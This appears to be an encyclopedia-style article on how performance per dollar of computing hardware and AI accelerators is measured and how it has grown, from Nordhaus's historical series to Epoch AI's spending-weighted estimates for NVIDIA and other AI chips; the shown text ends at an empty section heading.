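# Price-Performance Trends in AI Accelerators and Computing Hardware

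## What performance per dollar means for a computer chip

Performance per dollar, or price-performance, is the amount of computing a buyer gets for a given sum of money. For a computer chip, the usual calculation divides the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second by its purchase price. The ratio matters for AI accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, because computing is the largest expense in developing AI. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. When each dollar buys more arithmetic, a company with a fixed budget can train a larger model or serve more users.

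Published estimates of how fast performance per dollar improves differ widely. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different operations and divide by different prices. The H100, which the American chip designer NVIDIA announced in spring 2022, is a convenient example because many of its figures are public.

### The operation, the chip and its parts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. Training a given model takes a certain number of FLOP, and a chip's FLOP/s determine how long that takes. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both the count and the rate, and NVIDIA writes "TFLOPS" for trillions per second. The online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig et al., 2025) distinguishes the count from the rate.

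The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of programmable parallel processor that engineers first built to draw images. Only two of the 66 processing clusters on the main version of the chip can still handle graphics (NVIDIA, 2022). A specialized accelerator, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, is a chip designed for machine learning from the start.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, explain that specialization lets many arithmetic units share the same control circuitry, which lowers the overhead of each operation but narrows the range of jobs the chip can do. To show how large the overhead can be, they divide the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it completes per clock cycle. This gives about 148,000 transistors per operation, compared with their estimate of around 4,800 for a bare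 16-bit multiplier. Their rough guess is that only a third of the chip serves such operations, which would still make the overhead about tenfold.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H100 on a process node, or generation of chip manufacturing, that it calls 4N. The industry names nodes in nanometers, although no feature on the chip has that size. TSMC made the H100's predecessor, the A100, on its 7-nanometer node.

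A number format is the way a chip stores a number in bits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits lowers precision but reduces the amount of data to store and move, and on the H100, switching from FP16 to FP8 also doubles the arithmetic rate. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so most of their arithmetic happens in tensor cores, units inside the GPU that multiply small matrices in one step, much faster than the general arithmetic units can.

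The chip's headline speed follows from a short multiplication, which *peak FLOPS*, a reference page on Glenn Lockwood's website, sets out. Each tensor core performs 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick. Each step contains one multiplication and one addition, so that makes 1,024 FLOP. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, and its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second:

528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

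This rate, 989 trillion operations a second, is the H100's dense peak for 16-bit numbers, meaning its maximum rate without credit for skipping zeros. NVIDIA's February 2023 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion for the same operation, with a footnote explaining that the figure assumes sparsity and falls by half without it. Sparsity here means that two of every four stored values are zero. The chip skips those, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them.

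The H100's arithmetic units get their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory beside the processor. The chip has 80 gigabytes of it, and NVIDIA lists its bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing the dense peak by that bandwidth gives about 295 operations per byte. A program that does less arithmetic than this on each byte it fetches will leave the tensor cores idle part of the time.

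Large models also need many chips at once, and the links that carry data between them are called the interconnect. The H100's interconnect, NVLink, moves 900 gigabytes per second, roughly a quarter of the memory's rate. Thermal design power (TDP) is the maker's rating for how much power a chip draws and its cooling must remove. The H100's TDP is up to 700 watts.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real workload achieves. Austin and colleagues warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second may achieve only a tenth of that if it is busy moving a model's parameters around in memory.

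### Growth rates and doubling times

Researchers state improvement either as an annual factor or as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by a factor g every year, it multiplies by gᵗ over t years. The doubling time T is the value of t at which gᵗ equals 2, so

T = ln 2 / ln g, and conversely g = 2^(1/T).

| Annual factor g | Doubling time (years) | Time to grow tenfold (years) | Growth over ten years |
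|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.6 | 8.8 | 14x |
| 1.4x | 2.1 | 6.8 | 29x |
| 1.5x | 1.7 | 5.7 | 58x |
| 1.7x | 1.3 | 4.3 | 202x |
| 2x | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1,024x |

Small differences in annual growth (g) compound. After a decade, growth of 1.3x a year and growth of 1.5x a year give results that differ by a factor of about four. The cost of computation falls by a smaller percentage than performance per dollar grows. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 29% a year (1 − 1/1.4).

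Converting between growth rates and doubling times is also a quick way to check published numbers. For instance, Epoch AI's overview reports that chips' energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. Both figures can't be right if growth is steady, because efficiency growing 40% a year would double in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to growth of about 29% a year. The two figures may come from different samples, or one may be a mistake.

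### The cost of a FLOP, worked through

In the narrow sense, performance per dollar is a chip's computing speed divided by its price. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second. At $30,000, the price Epoch AI assigns to 2023 purchases in its analysis of chip sales, that is about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. But someone planning a training run wants to know the total number of operations a dollar will buy, and estimating that requires assumptions about power, service life and utilization.

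Suppose the owner runs the chip for five years at 40% utilization and pays $0.10 per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Five years contain about 43,800 hours, or 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds. The work done is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 1.58 × 10⁸ s ≈ 6.3 × 10²² FLOP.

At a constant 700 watts, the chip uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours over the same period, which cost about $3,100. Purchase and electricity together come to $33,100, and

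6.3 × 10²² FLOP / $33,100 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar,

or roughly 2 × 10¹⁸.

The result depends more on service life and utilization than on the price of electricity. Electricity makes up only about 9% of the total, so doubling its price to $0.20 lowers the result by less than a tenth. Shortening the service life from five years to three would lower it by almost 40%, and halving the utilization would halve it. The five-year service life and 40% utilization are both assumptions, and the actual figures vary among owners.

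The example covers only the chip and the power it draws. An H100 also needs a server with ordinary processors and memory, networking equipment, cooling and a building, and the owner usually pays interest on borrowed money. The total cost of ownership includes all of these expenses, along with the chip, its power, staff and repairs.

Rental prices give a rough idea of how much the omitted costs add. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a vendor's buying guide with later updates, cites an index of $2.82 per H100-hour in October 2026. At 40% utilization, a rented H100 performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so a dollar of rent buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, around a quarter of the figure above. The gap overstates the omitted costs because it also includes the provider's profit and the hours when the chip isn't rented.

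### Four choices behind every figure

Anyone who publishes a performance-per-dollar figure must choose which operation to count, which price to divide by, which chips to include, and whether to use peak or delivered performance.

The choice of operation alone can move the result by more than an order of magnitude. Here is the same H100, at the same $30,000, on NVIDIA's own peak figures:

| Operation | Peak (trillion per second) | Billion operations per second per dollar |
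|---|---|---|
| FP32, general arithmetic units | 67 | 2.2 |
| FP16, tensor cores, dense | 989 | 33 |
| FP8, tensor cores, dense | 1,979 | 66 |
| FP8, tensor cores, with sparsity | 3,958 | 132 |

Our World in Data, a statistics website, uses FP32 in its published series so that old and new chips are compared on the same measure. This leaves out most of the speed that AI developers get from an H100, which comes from the tensor cores. The H100's dense FP16 rate is about 15 times its FP32 rate; Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated a roughly tenfold difference for such chips in general, from limited data.

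Epoch AI's sales analysis instead uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak rate by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores about the same in FP16 (989 × 16) as in FP8 (1,979 × 8), so a chip does not score higher just because it uses shorter numbers. TPP does not remove the jump from general units to tensor cores, since the general units score only about a seventh as much (67 × 32).

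Chip prices are less certain than chip speeds. NVIDIA publishes no list price for the H100, so researchers rely on press reports, estimates and resellers' quotes. CFO Dive cited industry estimates of $25,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI uses $34,000 as the release price in its overview, but its sales analysis uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025. The H100 also comes in more than one version. The $25,000 to $30,000 price in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* applied to the cheaper PCIe card, whose dense FP16 peak is about 756 trillion operations per second. Pairing that price with the main version's 989 trillion overstates performance per dollar by about 30%.

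A deeper problem is whose price to use. Tom's Hardware also reported a loose estimate from the financial firm Raymond James that an H100 costs about $3,320 to make. At that price, the chip's performance per dollar would be nine times higher than at $30,000. The choice of price affects comparisons between companies because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, and NVIDIA's at what customers pay NVIDIA. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look better by comparison. Inflation matters less, though in the same analysis switching from current to constant dollars changed the annual growth rate by four percentage points.

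The sample of chips can matter as much as the price. Our World in Data leaves out TPUs and includes only GPUs used to train notable AI models or designed for machine learning. Epoch AI's hardware database covers more than 180 accelerators, including TPUs. A list of this kind counts a chip that sold in the millions the same as one that hardly sold. Epoch AI's sales analysis instead weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so it measures how much performance the average dollar bought rather than the most a dollar could buy. For late 2025, the average was about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar (the unit that results from measuring performance in TPP), while Google's TPU v6e offered 3.6 × 10¹².

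Even calculating peak performance involves some judgment, because a processor's clock speed depends on heat and power. According to Lockwood, the A100 can run at 1,410 megahertz but sustains about 1,305 on a standard supercomputer test. NVIDIA used to calculate the peak from the sustained speed, while the computer maker HPE/Cray assumed 1,095 megahertz. A lower assumed peak makes the same measured result look more efficient.

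Delivered performance is closer to what a buyer cares about, but it also depends on the workload and the software. NVIDIA now recommends cost per token, where a token is the short piece of text a language model reads or writes at one step. On its H100 product page, it cites an April 2026 benchmark in which the H100 produced a million tokens for about $0.09 and the newer B200 for about $0.02. The two chips ran different serving software, and the H100 served each user slightly faster, so the 4.5-fold gap does not reflect the hardware alone.

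## The cost of computation from hand calculation to graphics chips

The longest record of computing costs begins with clerks adding figures on paper. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives speeds and prices for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the Dell personal computers of 2006, and compares them all with a person working by hand. Many claims about the long-run pace of improvement in computing rely on this series or on others that share its data.

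### One scale for clerks and microprocessors

Nordhaus measures computing power relative to the speed of manual calculation. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. A machine's rating depends only on how fast it does the work, so the same scale covers machines built from gears, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors.

The work itself changes along the way. For machines up to about 1944 Nordhaus mostly had addition times. Many of these machines could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators added repeatedly. To compare them with electronic computers he could use a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

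power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × add time + multiply time) / 8]

The first bracket estimates how much information an operation handles. The second is the average time an operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication, which is about 16 seconds for a person with pencil and paper. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who also counted input and output time and calibrated the formula on real machines. For later computers, he used ratings in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or scores on SPEC, a suite of test programs that includes file compression, chess and fluid dynamics. The VAX 11-780, a minicomputer, is rated at 1 MIPS by convention, and Nordhaus estimates its performance at about 150 million times that of hand calculation.

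The early evidence is thin. A 1909 booklet from Burroughs, which made adding machines, claimed that a clerk with one of its machines worked six times as fast as a clerk without one. For the abacus, Nordhaus had evidence from a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where a champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. That result implies that the abacus was 4.5 times as fast as manual calculation, but Japanese licensing exams suggest that an ordinary abacus user was only about 10% faster than someone with a pencil. Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940.

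Nordhaus priced machines by what they would cost to rent for an hour. He assumed that the owner pays 10% a year in real interest, loses 10% a year to depreciation and runs the machine for 2,000 hours a year. A $1,000 machine therefore costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour. He added operating costs where he had estimates. For hand calculation, the cost is the clerk's wage. A million computations by hand take 278 hours, and his figure of $458 for them, in 2006 dollars, implies a wage of about $1.65 an hour.

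### The gains, and the break around 1945

Between 1850 and 2006, the amount of computation a dollar could buy rose by a factor of 7.1 trillion after inflation. The amount an hour's wages could buy rose more, by a factor of 73 trillion, because wages rose faster than prices.

Nordhaus gives growth as logarithmic rates, where a rate of r means multiplying by eʳ each year. The table converts his regression results into annual factors and doubling times, the measures used elsewhere in this field.

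| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Growth in computation per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 1.01x | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.57x | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.53x | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.44x | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 1.24x | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 2.10x | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.84x | 1.1 |

Growth before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A statistical test dates the break to 1944, although neighboring years fit almost as well. The median cost of a million computations fell only fivefold, from $458 by hand to $92 on the machines of 1900–1939. It then fell to $26 in the 1940s and about $0.76 in the 1950s. (The published table has $76.40 for the 1950s, but the growth rates Nordhaus derived from it are consistent only with $0.764.) Costs were already falling fast two decades before Gordon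 Moore's 1965 observation about transistor counts.

Computation per dollar grew about 1.21x a year on average over the whole 156 years, doubling every 3.6 years. This average is of little use for prediction because it combines nearly a century of almost no growth with six decades of very fast growth.

### What the splice can bear

Errors could have built up as so many measures were joined end to end. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague, Ray Fair, run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. Applying Moravec's formula to the run times gave a speed 4.7 × 10¹¹ times that of manual calculation, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ from the spliced index. This 15% gap is small for a series spanning eleven orders of magnitude. However, the check covers only arithmetic and compares only the two ends of the series, so an error in the middle could still make progress look too fast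 in one decade and too slow in the next.

Estimates of the total gain vary. Nordhaus's conclusion gives a gain of about 2 trillion-fold in constant dollars, while his table gives 7.1 trillion-fold. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), put the gain since 1900 at 1 to 5 trillion-fold. A 3.5-fold difference spread over 156 years changes the annual rate by less than one percentage point, but over a single decade it would change the rate by about 13 points.

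Growth estimates for shorter periods also depend on the test programs. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew by 62% a year (logarithmic) on Nordhaus's index and by 52% on WorldBench, a test of everyday PC software, a difference that compounds to a factor of 2.7 over the decade. The mix of machines in the sample changes too. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median computer's fast memory fell by half, most likely because small personal computers had entered a sample of larger machines. Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s happened or what caused it.

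Splicing also cannot remove the bias that comes from the choice of tasks. A 1900 adding machine could not have run a fluid dynamics program in any useful time, so a cost index based on today's tasks would have fallen even faster than one based on addition. The series supports the claim that computation per dollar has grown by roughly 50% or more per year since 1945, but it is weak evidence about any particular decade.

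Moravec's series shows how much estimates of progress before 1945 depend on method. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plotted the MIPS that $1,000 of computer would buy, for 150 machines. It described a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, or a doubling every four years, while Nordhaus found almost no progress in that period. Part of the gap may come from the operator's wages, which a machine's purchase price leaves out. From 1940 to 1980, Moravec found a millionfold gain, or a doubling every two years, which is much closer to Nordhaus's estimate.

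Ray Kurzweil drew a stronger conclusion from similar data. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he fitted a double exponential, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, to calculations per second per $1,000. The source list for *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* shows that he assembled his chart from magazine articles, online chronologies and an army report. One version consists of 49 famous computers, which are not a random sample. Nordhaus's table doesn't fit steady acceleration, because growth slowed for three decades after 1955 and again after 1995. According to *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Moravec later thought that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, but AI Impacts knew of no evidence for this.

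The agreement among the long series is weaker evidence than it appears because several of them share data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several series and found that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s in each. An early version of Nordhaus's series took much of its data from Moravec, and so, indirectly, did a series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a separate dataset by John McCallum, which Nordhaus then drew on for his 2007 version.

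### Why AI Impacts found slower progress

Epoch AI's 2022 comparison of earlier estimates lists a doubling time of 2.3 years for the historical performance per dollar of CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers, and 4.4 years for GPUs. The GPU estimate is from Asya Bergal of AI Impacts. The CPU estimate is from Sandberg and Bostrom, who got 2.3 years counting FLOP/s but 1.7 years counting MIPS. Because the CPU estimate depends on the measure used, the two figures do not reliably show that the pace halved.

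AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) first reported the slowdown. It found that peak FP32 performance per dollar for the cheapest GPUs was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with the project's figure of tenfold every four years for the previous quarter century. The GPU data, which ran from about 2011 to 2017, showed no sign of slowing within that period, so the slowdown appears only between two datasets that measure different things.

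In a follow-up for AI Impacts, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), Bergal used market prices to estimate separate trends for each kind of operation. Price per FLOPS took 17 years to fall tenfold for FP32, 10 years for FP16 and about 5 years for the FP16 multiply-adds that tensor cores perform. Transistors used for tensor cores can't be used for FP32 arithmetic, so a chip can improve quickly for AI while hardly improving at FP32. Bergal cautioned that the faster FP16 trend might be partly a one-time catch-up, as designers gave more of the chip to shorter number formats.

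At release prices, the FP32 figure was 12.5 years instead of 17. Epoch AI's 4.4-year doubling corresponds to 14.7 years, about midway between the two. Demand from cryptocurrency miners, which pushed up GPU prices in 2017, explains little of the result, because Bergal got about 16 years from the data before the rise. She also had few points to fit because she followed only the cheapest hardware. Epoch AI counted nine behind her multiply-add trend and thought that too few. Its own larger sample of GPUs gave about 2.5 years per doubling in FP32. The AI Impacts figures are decent evidence that FP32 arithmetic on the cheapest GPUs improved slowly in the 2010s, but they are little evidence about the arithmetic AI developers were buying.

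### Quality-adjusted prices

Government statisticians need to know how chip prices change while the chips themselves keep changing. A hedonic, or quality-adjusted, price index uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory, and then measures how the price of a fixed set of characteristics has changed.

Suppose a company sells four chips:

| Chip | Introduced | Performance score | Price |
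|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | 100 | $200 |
| B | Year 1 | 200 | $300 |
| C | Year 2 | 200 | $200 |
| D | Year 2 | 400 | $300 |

The average new chip costs $250 in both years, but a buyer who wants a score of 200 pays $300 in year 1 and $200 in year 2, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 33%. Price divided by score has halved, from $2.00 to $1.00 for the cheaper chips and from $1.50 to $0.75 for the more expensive ones. The two measures differ because a hedonic index, unlike a plain performance-per-dollar ratio, accounts for the fact that buyers in this example pay only 50% more for twice the performance.

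Nordhaus's series fell much faster than hedonic indexes for whole computers. The official US index for computers and peripherals fell about 16% a year relative to other prices between 1990 and 2004, while his estimate of the cost of computation fell about 44% a year between 1990 and 2002. He pointed out that the official indexes contained no direct measure of performance, and that computers include much besides computation. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor, and the disk drive, case and assembly were probably not getting cheaper as quickly as the processor.

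### The dispute over microprocessor prices after 2004

Official US statistics showed microprocessor prices falling rapidly until the early 2000s and then hardly at all, even as the chips kept improving. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argued that much of this slowdown was due to measurement error.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics used a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product over time. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* explains that each new chip enters the index as a separate item. In the invented example, if A and B stay on the price list at $200 and $300, the index records no change. The method works if the maker cuts the price of B when C arrives, because the index captures the improvement as a price drop. Intel, the dominant producer, used to make such cuts, but during the 2000s its posted prices began to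 change much less over a chip's life, as Byrne and colleagues documented.

Their preferred hedonic index follows the official index closely through 2004. From 2008 to 2013, it falls 43% a year, while the official index falls only 8%. After five years at those rates, a chip of constant quality would cost 6% of its starting price according to the hedonic index and 66% according to the official one.

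Byrne and colleagues, quoted in Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, left open why official computer prices fell slowly if processors were getting cheaper so fast. They suspected that the computer price index had problems of its own. The fast decline in processor prices before 2004 is also an uncertain measure of technological progress. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially, so some of the price fall in the 1990s reflected lower profit margins.

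An independent estimate supports the direction of the correction more strongly than its size. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) matched SPEC scores to processor prices and found that the cost of CPU computation fell about 19% a year from 2005 to 2015. The official semiconductor index it used, which covers a broader group of products, fell about 5% a year. After 2015, the paper's average and the official index were statistically indistinguishable.

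### From CPUs to GPUs

Coyle and Hampton set out to extend Nordhaus's record to 2022 and ran into the splicing problem again. They report growth as base-10 logarithms with a percent sign, so their 14.2% for GPUs from 2006 to 2015 means 1.39x more computation per dollar each year. By the same conversion, CPUs improved 1.57x a year from 2000 to 2005, 1.23x from 2005 to 2015 and 1.03x from 2015 to 2022. GPU improvement also slowed, but only to 1.21x a year.

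To combine the two, they needed to know how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs. Nobody had that figure, so they tried three assumptions, which gave doubling times that differed more than fourfold. If the GPU share reached 5% by the end of the period, computation per dollar grew 1.04x a year after 2015 and took 16 years to double. With shares from the Top500 list of supercomputers, where GPUs reached 45%, it doubled in about five years. With a share that grew to 50%, it doubled in 3.6 years, slightly faster than for GPUs alone, presumably because the index also counts the savings from switching to the cheaper processor.

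A GPU series cannot go back much further than the mid-2000s, because GPUs could do little besides graphics before then. Epoch AI dropped all pre-2006 models from its dataset, partly because CUDA, the NVIDIA software that lets programmers run general calculations on its GPUs, did not exist until 2007. GPU specifications changed at about the same time. Epoch AI found no arithmetic rate for NVIDIA's GeForce 7900 GX2 of 2006, but it found one for the GeForce 8800 GTX, released later that year. The newest series for NVIDIA's data-center chips, in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), also starts in the mid-2000s.

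## Performance per dollar of NVIDIA data-center GPUs since 2006

Researchers' estimates of growth in GPU performance per dollar since the mid-2000s range from about 30% to 50% a year. The main estimates all use peak speeds and purchase prices, but they cover different samples of chips and different operations.

Epoch AI's large 2022 estimate used a broad sample that included many consumer graphics cards. In 2023, Epoch AI added a smaller sample of chips used in machine learning. Emanuele Del Sozzo and three colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech studied only NVIDIA's data-center line in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Epoch AI's 2026 sales analysis covered AI chips from several companies. The table lists the results in that order, with the first two converted from doubling times.

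| Sample | Operations counted | Price | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | FP32 | Prices from two older datasets | 33% | 2.5 |
| 33 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | Release price or adjusted rental price, after inflation | 39% | 2.1 |
| NVIDIA's top data-center GPU of each year (18 chips), 2007–2025 | Dense FP16 | Launch price, before inflation | 37.5% | 2.2 |
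| 68 NVIDIA data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | Dense FP16 | Launch price, before inflation | 40.8% | 2.0 |
| 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | TPP | Estimated purchase price, after inflation | 49% | 1.7 |

### The estimates of 2022 and 2023

For its 2022 estimate, Epoch AI merged two older collections of 223 and 413 GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel and removed the duplicates. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of FP32 operations per second per dollar, which gave a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

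Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable machine-learning models, and every 2.95 years among the 57 GPUs with the best performance per dollar in a given month. Epoch AI still preferred 2.5 years as the doubling time for hardware progress. It suspected that AI labs had moved toward top cards over the period, which would steepen the trend for the cards they used even if no product line improved faster. The interval for the machine-learning subset, 1.54 to 3.13 years, also included 2.5 years.

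In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. For chips with a release price, it adjusted that price for inflation and spread it over two years. For Google's TPUs and other rental-only chips, it used Google Cloud's rental price on one day in July 2023 and assumed that 40% of it was profit.

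Both studies measured FP32 performance on general arithmetic units and left out tensor cores. By that measure, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, an AMD gaming card, offered the most performance per dollar in the 2023 data. In 4-bit integer arithmetic, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon. The studies are good evidence about the price of general-purpose arithmetic up to the early 2020s, but they provide little evidence about the performance AI developers got for their money.

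### NVIDIA's data-center line

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to each measure, which makes the annual growth rate e^β − 1. For each year they also picked the chip with the highest average of peak FP16, FP32 and FP64 performance, provided they could find a launch price.

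Among these top chips, dense FP16 performance grew 68.7% a year and the launch price grew 22.7%. Because both curves use the same chips and dates, dividing one growth factor by the other gives the growth in performance per dollar:

1.687 / 1.227 ≈ 1.375, or about 37.5% a year.

Performance per dollar improved by 40.8% a year across all 68 GPUs with a known price. It improved slightly more slowly for the top chips because their prices rose faster than prices across the whole line, which rose 14.8% a year. Power ratings rose more slowly than prices, so performance per watt improved faster than performance per dollar.

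A large part of the FP16 trend comes from one change in chip design. GPUs from before 2016 had no FP16 hardware, so the researchers used the FP32 rates for those chips instead. NVIDIA added FP16 units in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised the top chip's FP16 rate roughly tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold increase equals growth of almost 14% a year. Because this gain happened only once, the long-run rate probably overstates growth in periods without a similar change.

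Del Sozzo and colleagues compared their results with Epoch AI's, which put growth in FP16 performance per dollar at 30% a year. They attribute the difference partly to Epoch AI's wider mix of devices and partly to its separate tracking of tensor cores and general units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because both kinds of unit share limited space on the chip. Combining them is a sensible way to measure what a buyer gained, since the buyer will use whichever unit is faster. Separate trends are more useful for judging whether the gains can continue.

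The two groups' growth rates for FP32 performance per dollar almost match, at 31% and 30% a year, but they measure different things. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32, a format that tensor cores have supported since 2020, as FP32. TF32 numbers have only 19 bits, so part of the measured FP32 progress is a switch to less precise arithmetic. The chips they studied also gained FP32 speed much faster than Epoch AI's, at 51% a year compared with 28%, but rising prices offset most of the difference.

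Counting sparsity distorts the trend in a similar way. NVIDIA introduced hardware support for it in 2020, so including it doubles the rated speed of newer chips but not older ones. This raises the growth in FP16 performance per dollar from 40.8% to 49.7% a year. Double-precision (FP64) performance per dollar grew only 4.9% a year among GPUs with few FP64 units.

The sample also has weaknesses. The researchers left a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they could not find reliable prices. Every model counts equally, regardless of how many NVIDIA sold. The list of 102 GPUs includes six versions of the K40, a card from the early 2010s, while Epoch AI's 2022 study merged versions with the same specifications.

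### Weighting chips by spending

Epoch AI's sales analysis avoids the equal-weight problem by calculating the performance per dollar of everything buyers bought in a quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The sums cover 24 chips. The result equals the average of the chips' individual ratios, weighted by each chip's share of the quarter's spending. Epoch AI publishes those ratios relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, along with spending in billions of 2025 dollars, so anyone can redo the calculation.

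In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on A100s, $1.83 billion on H100s and $1.19 billion on other chips:

(0.76 × 0.63 + 1.83 × 0.80 + 1.19 × 1.28) / 3.78 ≈ 0.92

In the last quarter of 2025, the terms are the H100/H200, GB200, GB300, Trainium2, TPU v6e and other chips:

(0.61 × 1.00 + 15.51 × 1.76 + 32.03 × 2.33 + 1.34 × 4.38 + 1.63 × 5.88 + 9.00 × 2.42) / 60.12 ≈ 2.32

The ratio between the two quarters is 2.54. They are 2.75 years apart, so annual growth is 2.54^(1/2.75) ≈ 1.40, or 40%. Epoch AI reports 49%. The same calculation for every quarter shows where the difference comes from:

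| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

The 40% figure uses only the first and last quarters, while Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all 12. Repeating that fit on the averages in the table also gives 49%. The averages are flat at first and rise steeply later, so the first quarter is well above the fitted line (0.92 compared with 0.71), while the last is only slightly above it (2.32 compared with 2.14). As a result, the line triples over the period, but the actual average rises only 2.5-fold.

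Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024. The H100 was replacing the A100 during that time, but in early 2023 it offered only about 27% more performance per dollar. Buyers were also shifting toward NVIDIA. The "other" category, which includes most of Google's TPUs, valued at their manufacturing cost to Google, fell from 31% of spending at the start of 2023 to 13% at the end of the year.

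The flat period ended with Blackwell, the generation after the H100. The GB200, a Blackwell chip that NVIDIA sells in large rack systems, offered almost twice the H100's performance per dollar. Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending in the fourth quarter of 2024, 47% in the first quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of 2025. Average performance per dollar more than doubled between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, then rose about 2% in the fourth quarter of 2025.

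The 49% rate therefore reflects one change of chip generation and is a poor guide to any single year. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% probably understates the uncertainty, because it comes from statistical resampling and the analysis uses a single estimated price for most chips.

Trade policy also affects the average. The H20, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA weakened to meet US export rules for China, scored only 0.31 and accounted for about a tenth of spending in the third quarter of 2024. Without it, that quarter's average would be 1.12 instead of 1.03. The H20 had disappeared from the data by the end of 2025, which made the average's growth look a little faster. The H100's ratio also rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years, because Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the chip's price each year and adjusted for inflation.

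The average for the NVIDIA chips that Epoch AI lists separately rose from 0.75 to 2.13 between the first and last quarters. It grew about 46% a year, faster than the 40% for all chips.

### From the P100 to the GB300

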